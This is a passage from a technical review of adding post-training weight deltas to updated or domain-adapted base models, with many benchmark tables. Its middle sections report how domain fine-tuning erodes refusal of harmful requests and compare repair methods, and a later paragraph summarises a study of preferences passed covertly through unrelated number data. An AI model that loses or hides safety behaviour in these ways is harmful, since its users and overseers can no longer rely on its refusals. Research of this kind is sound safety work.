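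The delta restored almost all of the original assistant's safety. On the red-team set, the original gave 8 unsafe answers, while the medical and finance models with the delta gave 11 and 14. On BeaverTails, both did slightly better than the original.

Average scores on domain tests barely changed either, from 61.4% to 61.3% in medicine and from 74.5% to 74.1% in finance. Within finance, though, some scores changed a lot, with a fall from 74.4% to 67.6% on questions that require calculation over financial reports and a rise from 65.6% to 74.3% on judging the sentiment of financial sentences.

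The preference-training row is a very weak version of the missing comparison with fresh post-training. Thakkar and colleagues used 7,000 examples and trained only a small adapter. When they trained all the weights of the medical model instead, safe answers on BeaverTails rose to 89.6%. Meta's post-training was far larger, so these numbers show that its delta beats much smaller preference training but provide little evidence about retention. The results also don't include a check for false refusals, where a model turns down a harmless request.

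They got their best results with both the domain change and the delta at full strength, and scaling coefficients below 1 gave worse results. Fleshman and Van Durme had preferred half strength for factual questions. A developer who tunes the coefficient only on factual questions could therefore end up with a model that answers them well but is poor at refusing.

The method also failed in one case, the maths version of Qwen 2.5. Adding the delta made that model worse at maths and less safe, although it made the coding version safer with little loss of coding ability. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. The maths model might equally have moved too far from the shared base for the delta to work, and their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

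Their medical and finance models don't cleanly test raw text, because the models' developers mixed generated questions and answers into the domain text during continued pretraining. Some of the training data was therefore closer to an assistant's format, which may have made the delta fit better.

### Assistants fine-tuned on domain questions

Most later work on domain safety fine-tunes a finished assistant on questions and answers. The delta is already in the assistant's weights, so the new training can damage it. Adding an intact delta to a drifted base model is a different problem, though the two can look the same to a user.

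Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCOMM*, fine-tuned three assistants on telecommunications questions and measured how often they gave harmful answers on a test called DirectHarm. Training on the largest dataset, which had 600,000 examples, raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.0% to 36.7% for Llama 2 7B, from 11.3% to 27.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 18.2% to 34.5% for Qwen 2 7B. A set of just 80 questions, a fifth of which they held back for testing, raised the rates to 12.9%, 17.5% and 26.6% respectively, about as much as a set of 8,000 did.

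Domain training can do less damage than this. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned assistants with 1 to 2.6 billion weights on health, legal and finance questions. Among the models that already had safety training, the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest increase was 10.3 points, for Gemma 2 2B after health training.

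Paramkusham also tried to repair refusals by adding half of a "safety adapter", a weight change learned from 10,000 examples of preferred replies, but failures to refuse rose by another 1.3 points. The arithmetic resembles Thakkar and colleagues' method. However, adding weights can only bring in behaviour learned in the training that produced them, and the adapter was much weaker than a full delta from Meta's post-training. The assistants had also lost little safety in the first place.

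An earlier version of Paramkusham's results overstated Llama 3.2 1B's failure rate several times over, making it look as though the model's safety had collapsed. The scoring program looked for phrases such as "I can't" but did not recognise the curly apostrophe that the model often used, so it counted those refusals as harmful answers.

Several methods repair the damage more selectively. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) blends the fine-tuned assistant with the version from before fine-tuning. This reduced harmful answers in most but not all categories, including after training for medical assistance. *SafeMERGE* (2025) blends only the layers that have moved away from the direction of the original safety training. It combines them with the matching layers from a copy of the assistant that had extra safety training. When Djuhera and colleagues applied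 it to the worst of their telecom models, Llama 2, harmful answers fell from 36.7% to 6.9%, while accuracy on telecom questions fell only from 38.7% to 38.5%.

A model can also reach a low harmful rate by refusing too much. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, published in November, checked for this with 1,000 harmless instructions. SafeMERGE raised false refusals by 11 to 19 percentage points across five medical, legal and finance models. Their own repair changed them by between −0.8 and +1.3 points. It cut harmful answers to domain-specific requests as follows:

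| Fine-tuned model | Before repair (%) | After repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 17.0 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 20.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 71.8 | 7.0 |

Domain knowledge scores changed by no more than about three points. The repair worked very well for Gemma's finance model but did almost nothing for Llama's, which had a low rate to start with.

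### Bases trained on raw domain text

There is little direct evidence about refusals when a full delta is added to a base model that has been further pretrained on raw specialist text. The most alarming figures come from a slightly different case, two published telecom models tested by Djuhera and colleagues. The models' developers continued pretraining Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B on standards and research papers, then taught them to follow instructions with new data instead of a delta. On DirectHarm, both telecom models gave harmful answers to about 78% of prompts, compared with 12.2% and 6.8% for the official Llama and Gemma assistants. On a second test, HexPhi, the telecom models' rates were 73.0% and 88.5%.

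These models never received the official delta, and their new instruction data contained no explicit safety examples. Djuhera and colleagues did not test the same instruction data on an untouched base, so the telecom text may not be the cause of the models' low safety. The original Llama 3 base also had low safety scores, which suggests that a base model has few refusals to lose. The result does show that fresh post-training can produce a much less safe model than an old delta does if the new data leaves out refusals.

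SafeLoRA, one repair method, uses the old delta, the difference between the official assistant's weights and its base's, to identify the directions in which safety training moved the weights. In layers where the domain update differs too much from those directions, it keeps only the part of the update that lies along them. This lowered DirectHarm scores to 22.8% for the Llama model and 21.5% for Gemma. Repeating the instruction training with 2,500 safety examples mixed in lowered them further, to 15.5% and 13.5%, and SafeMERGE's scores were slightly lower still. Djuhera and colleagues did not report results for the simplest option, adding the whole delta to the telecom base.

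Hirano and Imajo (2024), in *The Construction of Instruction-tuned LLMs for Finance without Instruction Data*, used that option in Japanese finance. They trained a 14-billion-parameter base model for five passes over 370 million tokens of central bank speeches, company reports and similar documents, then added the old delta at full strength. Some of this corpus also took the form of generated questions and answers. The learning rate started at a twentieth of the rate in the Dr. Fantasy experiment and fell to zero, so the base model's weights may not have changed much.

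GPT-4o gave the transferred model's replies to 360 questions an average score of 2.58 out of 10, compared with 0.19 for the drifted base. On translation, the transferred model scored only 0.30, compared with 2.68 for the original base. The original assistant is not a useful comparison because it averaged 0.03, far below its own base, which suggests a problem with how it was run.

Hirano and Imajo ran no safety benchmark, but they asked both models how to make money through illegal trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The original assistant produced no output, while the transferred model produced a warning that the law prohibits this, a description of the penalties and a recommendation to invest legally.

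## Official version updates: Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen 2 to 2.5

When a developer releases a new version of a base model, a new official assistant usually comes with it, so an old delta added to the new base has an obvious rival. Three studies built the same model from Meta's releases, the Llama 3.1 base with 8 billion weights plus the full Llama 3 delta. They disagree about whether it follows instructions better than the official Llama 3.1 assistant. These are their IFEval scores in percent:

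| Study | Scoring | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3 assistant | Transferred model | Llama 3.1 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Average of strict and loose | 36.4 | 76.6 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| Cao and colleagues | Not stated | 32.3 | 66.2 | 72.3 | 71.5 |
| Jindal and colleagues | Strict, by prompt | 7.02 | 35.30 | 29.39 | 35.49 |

### Why the IFEval results disagree

The transferred model's lead in Cao and colleagues' tests is negligible. All their IFEval scores are within a tenth of a point of a multiple of 1/130, which suggests that they used about 130 prompts instead of the full 541. If so, the lead is one prompt. The deficit in Jindal and colleagues' tests is 33 prompts out of 541, which is harder to attribute to chance.

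The scoring rules differ, but they can't explain the change of sign. Jindal and colleagues report all four versions of the IFEval score, and the transferred model scores 6.1 to 7.2 points below the official assistant on every one.

The prompts are a more likely cause. Lin and colleagues used the evaluation settings that Meta published for Llama 3, while Jindal and colleagues seem to have left out the chat template. Without the template, a model receives plain text, and its reply may depend more on how its base continues such text. The scores are consistent with this. In Jindal and colleagues' tests, the Llama 3.1 base did worse than the Llama 3 base on its own, with the old delta and with the new one. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it did better in all three cases. So the two studies differ mainly in which base scores higher under their prompts, but that difference is attributed to the old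 delta.

The template can make a large difference. In *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) added an assistant's delta to a heavily retrained base with 8 billion weights and ran the same 20 IFEval prompts with two templates. With a template that the delta's post-training had never used, 12 replies got stuck in loops and the model scored 17.9%. With the delta's own template, one reply looped and the model scored 60.8%. Confirming that the template explains Jindal and colleagues' result would require rerunning their models with the right one.

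### MATH: an old delta on a new base, and the reverse

MATH separates decay from obsolescence better than IFEval does, because the two official assistants are so far apart. Lin and colleagues also ran the transfer backwards, adding the Llama 3.1 delta to the Llama 3 base, which completes the table (scores in percent):

| Base | No delta | Llama 3 delta | Llama 3.1 delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 17.3 | 28.8 | 44.7 |
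| Llama 3.1 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |

The Llama 3 delta adds 11.5 points to its own base and 10.6 to the Llama 3.1 base, so it lost about a point in transfer. The transferred model is 20.4 points behind the Llama 3.1 assistant. Nearly all of that gap must exist because the Llama 3 delta is outdated, since the Llama 3.1 delta lifts even the old base to 44.7%. Decay in transfer could explain much of the gap only if Meta's Llama 3 recipe would add far more to the new base than it did to the old one, even though the two bases start only two points apart.

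Tool use shows the same pattern on a larger scale. On API-Bank, which tests how well models call software functions, Cao and colleagues scored the 8B Llama 3 assistant at 48.9%, the transferred model at 51.9% and the Llama 3.1 assistant at 82.1%.

The reverse transfer is useful to someone who has adapted an older base, for example to a particular language, and wants newer post-training without redoing the adaptation. On five of Lin and colleagues' six tests, the Llama 3 base with the newer delta matched or beat the Llama 3 assistant. On the sixth, GPQA, it scored 25.9% against the assistant's 31.5%. The newer delta adds 9.4 points on GPQA to the Llama 3.1 base but only 3.6 to the Llama 3 base. On MMLU it adds 6.1 and 3.3 points respectively. The gains on IFEval, which tests instruction following, are nearly the same for the two bases, at 44.1 and 42.1 points.

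Lin and colleagues repeated the reverse transfer with the Tülu 3 assistant, which is built on Llama 3.1. Tülu 3's developers released a model after each stage of post-training, so comparing the deltas shows whether later stages are harder to transfer. Each row includes the stages above it, except the last row, which is Tülu 3.1, a later release that used a different form of reinforcement learning.

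| Post-training in the delta | MATH, own base | MATH, Llama 3 base | IFEval, own base | IFEval, Llama 3 base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.6 | 26.3 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Preference training | 42.4 | 38.1 | 81.7 | 82.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.4 | 37.6 | 81.5 | 82.4 |
| Tülu 3.1 | 43.3 | 39.5 | 84.1 | 82.6 |

The maths scores drop by 4 to 6 points, and the weaker base accounts for 2 of those. The drop does not grow as more training stages are included, so preference training and reinforcement learning seem to transfer about as well as supervised fine-tuning. This is some evidence against a concern the first section's measurements might raise, that the small, precise weight changes from these two methods would be the first to break.

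### What the 95% figure measures

For the 70B models, Cao and colleagues report that the Llama 3.1 base with the old delta reaches about 95% of the Llama 3.1 assistant's performance. It averages 75.9% on the twelve benchmarks in their table, and the Llama 3.1 assistant averages 80.1%. But the unchanged Llama 3 assistant averages 76.2%, which is also 95% of the new assistant's score, so the figure mostly reflects how close the scores of Meta's two assistants already were.

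At 8B, the transferred model averages 59.9%, compared with 58.9% for the Llama 3 assistant and 66.3% for the Llama 3.1 assistant. The new base added one point, so a user who already has the Llama 3 assistant would gain little from the transferred model on general tests like these. The reason to make it would have to be knowledge in the new base that the tests don't measure.

### The additive prediction

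Written as a formula, Cao and colleagues' forecast from the first section is:

predicted score = new base + old assistant − old base

For MATH at 8B this gives 11.3 + 27.6 − 10.4 = 28.5%, and the transferred model scored 28.9%.

Across all their metrics the forecast explained over 99% of the variation, with a slope of 0.98, but single skills can miss it badly:

| Model and test | Predicted | Actual |
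|---|---|---|
| 70B, API-Bank | 60.6 | 82.9 |
| 70B, MATH | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| 8B, IFEval | 58.5 | 72.3 |
| 70B, GPQA | 49.1 | 42.2 |
| 70B, MGSM | 93.0 | 84.1 |

Because the scores range so widely, a pooled fit can explain more than 99% of their variation and still miss badly on a few skills. Suppose 500 scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. Their total squared variation is 500 × 25² = 312,500, and 1% of that is 3,125. If seven skills, perhaps including refusing harmful requests, each fell 20 points short of the prediction, they would add only 7 × 20² = 2,800 to the squared error. The fit would still explain more than 99% of the variation if its other predictions were nearly exact.

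The formula is weak because it relies on base scores. The 70B base's API-Bank score dropped from 37.9% to 13.3% between versions, so the formula predicts the same drop for the transferred model. But the transferred model scored only 2.3 points below the old assistant. The bases probably formatted their answers differently, and the delta overrides that difference.

It is more accurate to simply predict that the transferred model will score the same as the old assistant. Over the eleven benchmarks with base scores, this prediction is off by an average of 1.2 points at 70B and 2.0 at 8B, compared with 5.8 and 4.0 for the additive rule. It only works because the two bases are so similar. After continued pretraining on a new subject, the old assistant's score would be a poor guide to the transferred model's knowledge of that subject.

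### Changing the strength of the delta

Cao and colleagues also varied the scaling coefficient from 0.5 to 1.5 for the Llama 3 delta on the Llama 3.1 bases. Most of the curves they show rise and fall gently, with a peak near 1. They conclude that the delta from Meta's post-training was already at the best strength for these models. The curves are also evidence that the delta fits the new base, since a badly fitting delta would probably have done better at a lower strength. However, the sweep does not cover refusals.

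### Moving a specialist's delta

The same arithmetic works for a delta made by someone other than the developer. Cao and colleagues took a community-made medical assistant built on Llama 3 8B and applied its delta to the Llama 3.1 base. Across six medical subjects, the original medical model averages 93.0%, the transferred one 89.8% and Meta's Llama 3 assistant 77.5%. The transferred model lost about a fifth of the original's advantage over Meta's assistant, but it scored 75.4% on IFEval, up from the original's 52.3%.

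Adding half of the medical delta and half of Llama 3.1's official delta to the Llama 3.1 base raised IFEval further, to 82.3%, and MATH from 24.4% to 40.8%, but the medical average fell to 84.1%. In this case, combining the deltas partly remedied obsolescence but lost some of the specialist knowledge.

Lin and colleagues did something similar for languages. They fine-tuned the Llama 3 assistant on roughly 15,000 examples each of Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added each change to the Llama 3.1 assistant. The scores are for a translated version of MMLU:

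| Language | Llama 3, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 assistant | Llama 3.1 with the old change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 30.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Turkish | 43.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |
| Sinhala | 29.0 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

The old change helped only where the old fine-tuned model still beat the new assistant, which is easy to check before building anything.

### Qwen at 1.5 billion weights

Jindal and colleagues ran the same exchange between Alibaba's Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, in the versions with 1.5 billion weights, and it almost completely failed. The Qwen 2.5 base averages 51.24% over their sixteen scores. Adding the Qwen 2 delta raises that to 51.35%, while Qwen 2.5's own assistant reaches 53.65%. The contrast with Llama is clearest in the number of points each delta adds:

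| Delta | Gain on its own base | Gain on the other version's base |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 11.30 | 10.44 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12.85 | 12.61 |
| Qwen 2, 1.5B | 1.62 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 2.41 | 0.47 |

Part of the explanation is that the Qwen deltas have little effect on these tests even when added to their own base models, possibly because of the missing template, so there was little to transfer. But that can't be the full explanation, because on the most lenient IFEval measure, the Qwen 2.5 delta raises its own base from 28.15% to 39.09% but the Qwen 2 base only from 25.84% to 27.22%. On the strictest measure, the Qwen 2 base passes only one more of the 541 prompts with this delta.

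Jindal and colleagues suggest that their method may be less reliable on small models. They list Qwen models with 0.5 and 7 billion weights among those chosen for their experiments, but they report Qwen results only for the 1.5 billion model, so we can't compare sizes within the family. The experiments by Qin and colleagues, published in October 2026, are more informative about size and drift.

### Newer models and reasoning deltas

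Qin and colleagues worked with diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many passes, in any order, instead of writing from left to right. Developers often make one by taking an ordinary base model and training it further, sometimes on hundreds of billions of tokens. The result is a severely drifted base, and Qin and colleagues added the ordinary assistant's delta to it. They picked the scaling coefficient on one test per model pair and kept it for the others. "Own assistant" below is the diffusion base after its developers' own post-training:

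| Source of the delta, and the diffusion base | Test | Base | Transferred | Own assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Dream | IFEval | 49.7 | 59.2 | 63.0 |
| | MATH-500 | 20.8 | 40.2 | 38.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion | IFEval | 23.2 | 60.6 | 68.0 |
| | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 52.6 | 76.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B with reasoning, DreamReasoner | MATH-500 | 68.0 | 76.0 | 93.6 |
| | AIME 2024 | 5.8 | 21.2 | 71.7 |
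| | AIME 2025 | 12.1 | 16.2 | 56.7 |

The Ministral result makes small size a less convincing explanation for the Qwen failure, though Ministral's 3 billion weights are still twice Qwen's 1.5 billion. Dream is evidence against the idea that large drift alone ruins a transfer. The change in weights from the Qwen 2.5 base to Dream has a length of 729, compared with 23 for the delta, yet most of the delta's benefit still came through.

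These comparisons don't measure retention, because the developers' recipes differ. Qin and colleagues came closer to measuring it in a controlled test. They fine-tuned an ordinary base and its diffusion counterpart on the same 100,000 maths examples, and did the same for code. Adding the ordinary base's delta to the diffusion model recovered much of the gain from training that model directly, and sometimes exceeded it.

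Reasoning transferred much less well. Qwen 3's post-training teaches it to work through long solutions before answering, and its assistant scored 72.1% on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition. On that test, the transferred model gained less than a quarter of what DreamReasoner gained from its own post-training, and on AIME 2025 it gained less than a tenth. One possible reason is the delta's length of 189, eight times that of the ordinary Qwen 2.5 delta. The upper limit on interference grows with the product of the drift and delta lengths, which is about five times as large here as for Dream. Long solutions also give small faults more chances to cause a wrong answer.

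Reasoning changes were easier to transfer in two papers that didn't involve a switch to diffusion. *Reasoning Vectors* (2025) isolated the change that reinforcement learning made to a model and found that it worked consistently at full strength in compatible assistants. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) added a similar change to models fine-tuned on new facts, which helped them use those facts to answer questions.

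The best scaling coefficient was also much less predictable than in the Llama sweep, ranging from 0.1 to 1.4 across the model pairs. A model's distance from its base is evidently a poor guide to whether a particular delta will help. Two diffusion models for code, Dream-Coder and DiffuCoder, both descend from the Qwen 2.5 coding base and had moved similar distances from it, 589 and 627. At a coefficient of 0.6, the coding assistant's delta raised Dream-Coder's score on HumanEval+, a programming test, from 57.9% to 67.1%. On DiffuCoder, every coefficient that Qin and colleagues tried lowered the score, which fell from 61.6% to 47.6% at a coefficient of 0.4.

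### Whether each pair shares a training run

A remaining explanation for the Qwen result is that Qwen 2.5 1.5B may not have been trained from Qwen 2 1.5B's weights. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change a network's output. So even with the same architecture, nothing makes separate training runs put the same function in the same place, and a delta from one run would change more or less arbitrary weights in the other.

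None of the three studies establishes the ancestry of either pair. Jindal and colleagues treat the models in each pair as having a common ancestor, but their only evidence is that Llama 3.1's base trained on more and better data and that Qwen 2.5's has more knowledge and better capabilities. These differences could also appear if the newer bases were trained from scratch. Cao and colleagues allow for an updated base to be either newly pretrained or continually pretrained, and don't say which Llama 3.1 is.

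The weights suggest that Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have a common origin. A delta that raises another base's IFEval score by over 40 points is very unlikely to be changing arbitrary weights. Cao and colleagues also found that the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 deltas point in notably similar directions, which they attribute to shared post-training data. Shared data alone would not be enough, because unrelated networks would encode the same training in different weights. Dissimilar deltas, however, would not rule out a common origin. In Qin and colleagues' controlled test, the ordinary and diffusion deltas were almost at right angles, yet they changed the model's internal activity in related ways.

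The transferred Qwen models score almost exactly like their bases, as one would expect if Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 were unrelated networks. In an unrelated network, a delta is little better than a random change of the same size, so it should do almost nothing. But a very long continuation of one training run could have the same effect, since Lin and colleagues found that deltas can fail even between distant checkpoints of a single model.

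Either of two methods for comparing weights could show whether the two Qwen bases are related, and therefore whether there was any reason to expect the old delta to work. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. These tests reliably separated related from unrelated pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. Simple similarity would have been misleading there, because CodeLlama, which derives from Llama 2, diverged from it more than two independently trained models diverged from each other. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) offers the other method, a fingerprint computed from the weights that separates model families.

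## Checkpoints from one training run: OLMo 2

With official releases, it is unclear whether the new base model was trained from the old one, and the post-training recipes differ. Lin and colleagues avoided both problems by using OLMo 2 7B, a base model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout its training. They fine-tuned five checkpoints in the same way, then added each of the five deltas to the other four checkpoints. Retention can therefore be measured by comparing each transferred model with the same checkpoint fine-tuned directly.

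The fine-tuning used only maths data, 220,000 worked problems from the Tülu 3 collection, because training on a full set of instruction data would have taken too much compute. Each run lasted 30,000 steps with eight examples per step, a little over one pass through the data.

Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the model's technical report, give the batch size as 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens. One pretraining step is therefore about 4.19 million tokens, which puts the checkpoints here:

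| Checkpoint | Place in the run | Total tokens | Tokens since the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 steps of general pretraining | 1.26 trillion | – |
| 2 | 600,000 steps | 2.52 trillion | 1.26 trillion |
| 3 | 929,000 steps, the end of this stage | 3.90 trillion | 1.38 trillion |
| 4 | 6,000 steps of the second stage | 3.92 trillion | 25 billion |
| 5 | 12,000 steps, the end of this stage | 3.95 trillion | 25 billion |

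The training text changes between checkpoints 3 and 4. Over 95% of the first stage is web data. About half of the second stage is more strictly filtered web text, a fifth is maths and a sixth is instruction data. The rest is encyclopedias, academic papers and answered questions.

### Scores and retention on GSM8K

These are the GSM8K scores in percent. Each column is a receiving checkpoint, and each row in the middle is the delta added to it:

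| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delta | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Delta from 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Delta from 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Delta from 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Delta from 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| Delta from 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Fresh fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

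When checkpoint 2's delta goes onto checkpoint 3, for example, it adds 15.4 points where fresh fine-tuning adds 36.0, so retention is (39.8 − 24.4) ÷ (60.4 − 24.4) = 43%. The same calculation for every pair gives:

| Retention | On 1 | On 2 | On 3 | On 4 | On 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta from 1 | – | 23% | 21% | −330% | −459% |
| Delta from 2 | 18% | – | 43% | −345% | −482% |
| Delta from 3 | 3% | 18% | – | 37% | 48% |
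| Delta from 4 | −4% | −4% | −5% | – | 116% |
| Delta from 5 | −4% | −11% | −1% | 75% | – |

The 116% probably means the transfer lost nothing, not that the old delta was better than a new one. The transferred model beat the freshly fine-tuned one by 1.6 points, or 21 of 1,319 problems, in a single run of each.

Among the first three checkpoints, transferred deltas always help but give less than half the gain of fresh fine-tuning, much worse than the Llama 3 delta's almost complete transfer to Llama 3.1. Deltas from checkpoints 4 and 5 give the first three essentially no improvement. Checkpoint 3's delta still helps checkpoints 4 and 5, but those from checkpoints 1 and 2 do serious damage, lowering their scores by 37 to 48 points. For example, checkpoint 1's delta takes checkpoint 4 from 64.5% to 27.5%. The huge negative percentages exaggerate these losses because fresh fine-tuning adds only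 10 or 11 points to the later checkpoints.

### What 6,000 steps changed

Checkpoint 2's delta raises checkpoint 3's score by 15.4 points, even though checkpoint 3 has trained on 1.38 trillion more tokens than checkpoint 2. The same delta lowers checkpoint 4's score by 38.6 points, although checkpoint 4 has trained on only 25 billion more tokens than checkpoint 3.

Those 6,000 steps were also small. On the published schedule, the learning rate had dropped to about a fifth of its peak by the end of the first stage, and the second stage then lowered it steadily to zero. Multiplying the number of steps by the average learning rate crudely estimates how far training could have moved the weights. Assuming the second stage started at the rate where the first one stopped, this estimate is about 130 times larger between checkpoints 2 and 3 than between 3 and 4. So checkpoint 3 is probably much closer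 to checkpoint 4 than to checkpoint 2, by plain distance between weights as well as by token count.

The new data seems the most likely cause. Walsh and colleagues trained the model from the end of the first stage on another 50 billion tokens of the old mix, while lowering the learning rate in the same way. Its score on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems went from 28.5% to 27.0%. Then they tried 576 million tokens, about a third of them maths, and the score rose to 63.5%. The model normally reads that much text in 140 steps. These tests concern the base model's ability and involve no deltas, but they show that a small amount of the right text can quickly change the skill that the maths delta is supposed to improve.

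The second-stage data also probably overlaps with the fine-tuning data. The second-stage mix includes TuluMath, a set of 220,000 documents that Walsh and colleagues made by asking GPT-4o to write and solve maths problems suited to various imagined people. Lin and colleagues' 220,000 fine-tuning examples are "persona" problems of the same kind. The mix also contains GSM8K's training problems and copies of them with different numbers. By checkpoint 4, the base had therefore already learned much of what the fine-tuning teaches, which would explain why fresh fine-tuning adds 11 points there, compared with 36 at checkpoint 3.

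This suggests that later deltas don't help earlier checkpoints because they contain only the final refinements to a skill the earlier checkpoints haven't learned yet. A delta made at checkpoint 5 would therefore improve checkpoint 3 very little, even if it fitted the new base perfectly.

It doesn't explain the damage in the other direction. Deltas 1 and 2 may impose a cruder way of solving problems on models that have since learned a better one. This would fit the scores of checkpoints 4 and 5, which end up similar to those the same deltas give the weaker models. Another possible cause is a fault in the format of the answers, like the one in the news experiment. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, checkpoint 1's delta raises checkpoint 4 from 11.6% to 19.2%, so the receiving models are not simply broken.

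### Closeness or strength

Lin and colleagues explain their results by saying that transfer works best between models whose weights are close together, and that a base model has to be strong enough to use a transferred delta. They describe this ability as emergent.

Their evidence for strength is the gap between fresh fine-tuning and the best transferred model at each checkpoint. It shrinks from 26.1 points at checkpoint 1 to 24.1, 20.6 and 2.8, and at checkpoint 5 the transferred model is ahead. But this measure overstates how well transfer works at the later checkpoints. Fresh fine-tuning adds only 11.2 points to checkpoint 4, so even a delta with no effect would have trailed by only that much.

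Retention avoids that problem but still can't separate the two explanations, because the strongest checkpoints also have the closest donors. Checkpoints 4 and 5 are 25 billion tokens apart and share a data mix, while no weak checkpoint has a donor that is within a trillion tokens and shares its mix. Transfer between 4 and 5 works best, as both explanations predict.

Strength alone can't explain the gains in the matrix, which must also depend on the particular pair of delta and base. Suppose each gain were the product of one number for the delta's quality and one for the base's receptiveness. Checkpoint 1's delta raises checkpoint 2 and lowers checkpoint 4, so those two bases would need numbers with opposite signs. But checkpoint 3's delta raises both, which requires the same sign.

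The results on MATH500 are less consistent. Transfer between checkpoints 4 and 5 again works very well, with 107% retention in one direction and 96% in the other. But the first three checkpoints mostly don't benefit one another on this test, although Lin and colleagues describe them as a group that does. Every transferred delta lowers the scores of checkpoints 1 and 2. On checkpoint 3, the delta from checkpoint 1 retains 63% and the delta from checkpoint 2 only 12%, the opposite of what we would expect if closer checkpoints transferred better. Some of this is surely noise, since fresh fine-tuning adds just 10 points to checkpoint 3.

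A better experiment would take little compute. Walsh and colleagues released thousands of intermediate checkpoints, so someone could fine-tune one from 300,000 steps and add the delta to one from about 306,000. Both bases would be weak and close together. If nearly all of the gain survived, the closeness of the bases would be the better explanation, and if little survived, their strength would be. Adding checkpoint 3's delta to a model trained for 50 billion more tokens on the old data mix would show how much of the break at checkpoint 4 is due to the new data.

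### A different kind of transfer between checkpoints

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) provides some separate evidence on distance, although it doesn't involve adding deltas. The researchers studied how a model can pick up a preference from data that seems unrelated to it. They fine-tuned a "teacher" to favour some animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" on those numbers and measured how much more likely it was than a control student to name the animal.

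They did this for every pairing of thirteen checkpoints from the second half of a pretraining run, and repeated the grid for several runs, mainly of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. A formula that multiplies one number for the teacher by one for the student, and corrects for how close the two checkpoints were, explained 95 to 98% of the variation within the Pythia grids. It predicted held-out results nearly as well.

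In a second version of the experiment, the student learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead. Teachers from step 2,000 passed their preference on to late students in all 33 grids, while late teachers passed almost nothing to a student from step 2,000. The checkpoints are equally far apart in both directions, so distance can't explain the difference.

A student in these experiments is trained, so it can adapt to what the teacher provides, whereas adding a delta changes the weights by fixed amounts. The findings therefore don't measure how much of a delta survives. They do make it more plausible that donor and receiver each matter separately, as in the strength explanation for receivers. The simple product may work for Pythia but not for OLMo 2 because Pythia's data mix stayed the same throughout pretraining.

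### Whether the checkpoints are linearly connected

Lin and colleagues make their closeness explanation more specific by claiming that transfer works best when the models lie in a linearly connected region. Two models are linearly connected if every weighted average of their weights performs about as well as the models themselves, which can be tested by scoring blends of the two in various proportions. The preprint reports no such test and no distances between the checkpoints' weights, so the claim rests on the transfer scores it is meant to explain.

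Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, measured connectivity directly, though in RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model used mainly for classifying text. They continued its pretraining on biomedical papers, then product reviews, then computer science papers, then news. After fine-tuning the original and the updated models on the same task, they scored 25 blends between them. Scores dipped slightly in the middle but mostly matched those at the two ends, while blends with an independently pretrained RoBERTa scored far worse.

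When Qin, Qian and colleagues applied the old fine-tuning to the updated models, performance fell quickly at first, then levelled off well above that of a model with no fine-tuning. Models can therefore remain connected even when a delta loses part of its value. Here too, the amount of training didn't determine how well the old fine-tuning worked. It worked best on the last of the four models, which had trained the longest, and the researchers suggest that this is because news most resembles RoBERTa's original data.

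The distance between two networks' weights also doesn't always predict whether a straight path of low loss connects them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made small changes to copies of a network, trained the copies identically, and measured the distance between them and the barrier, which is the rise in loss along the straight line from one to the other. Distance and barrier were closely correlated in small image models, but had little or no correlation in fine-tuned language models. They also fine-tuned checkpoints of the first OLMo on GSM8K and found that longer pretraining can make the outcome of fine-tuning more sensitive to small changes in the weights.

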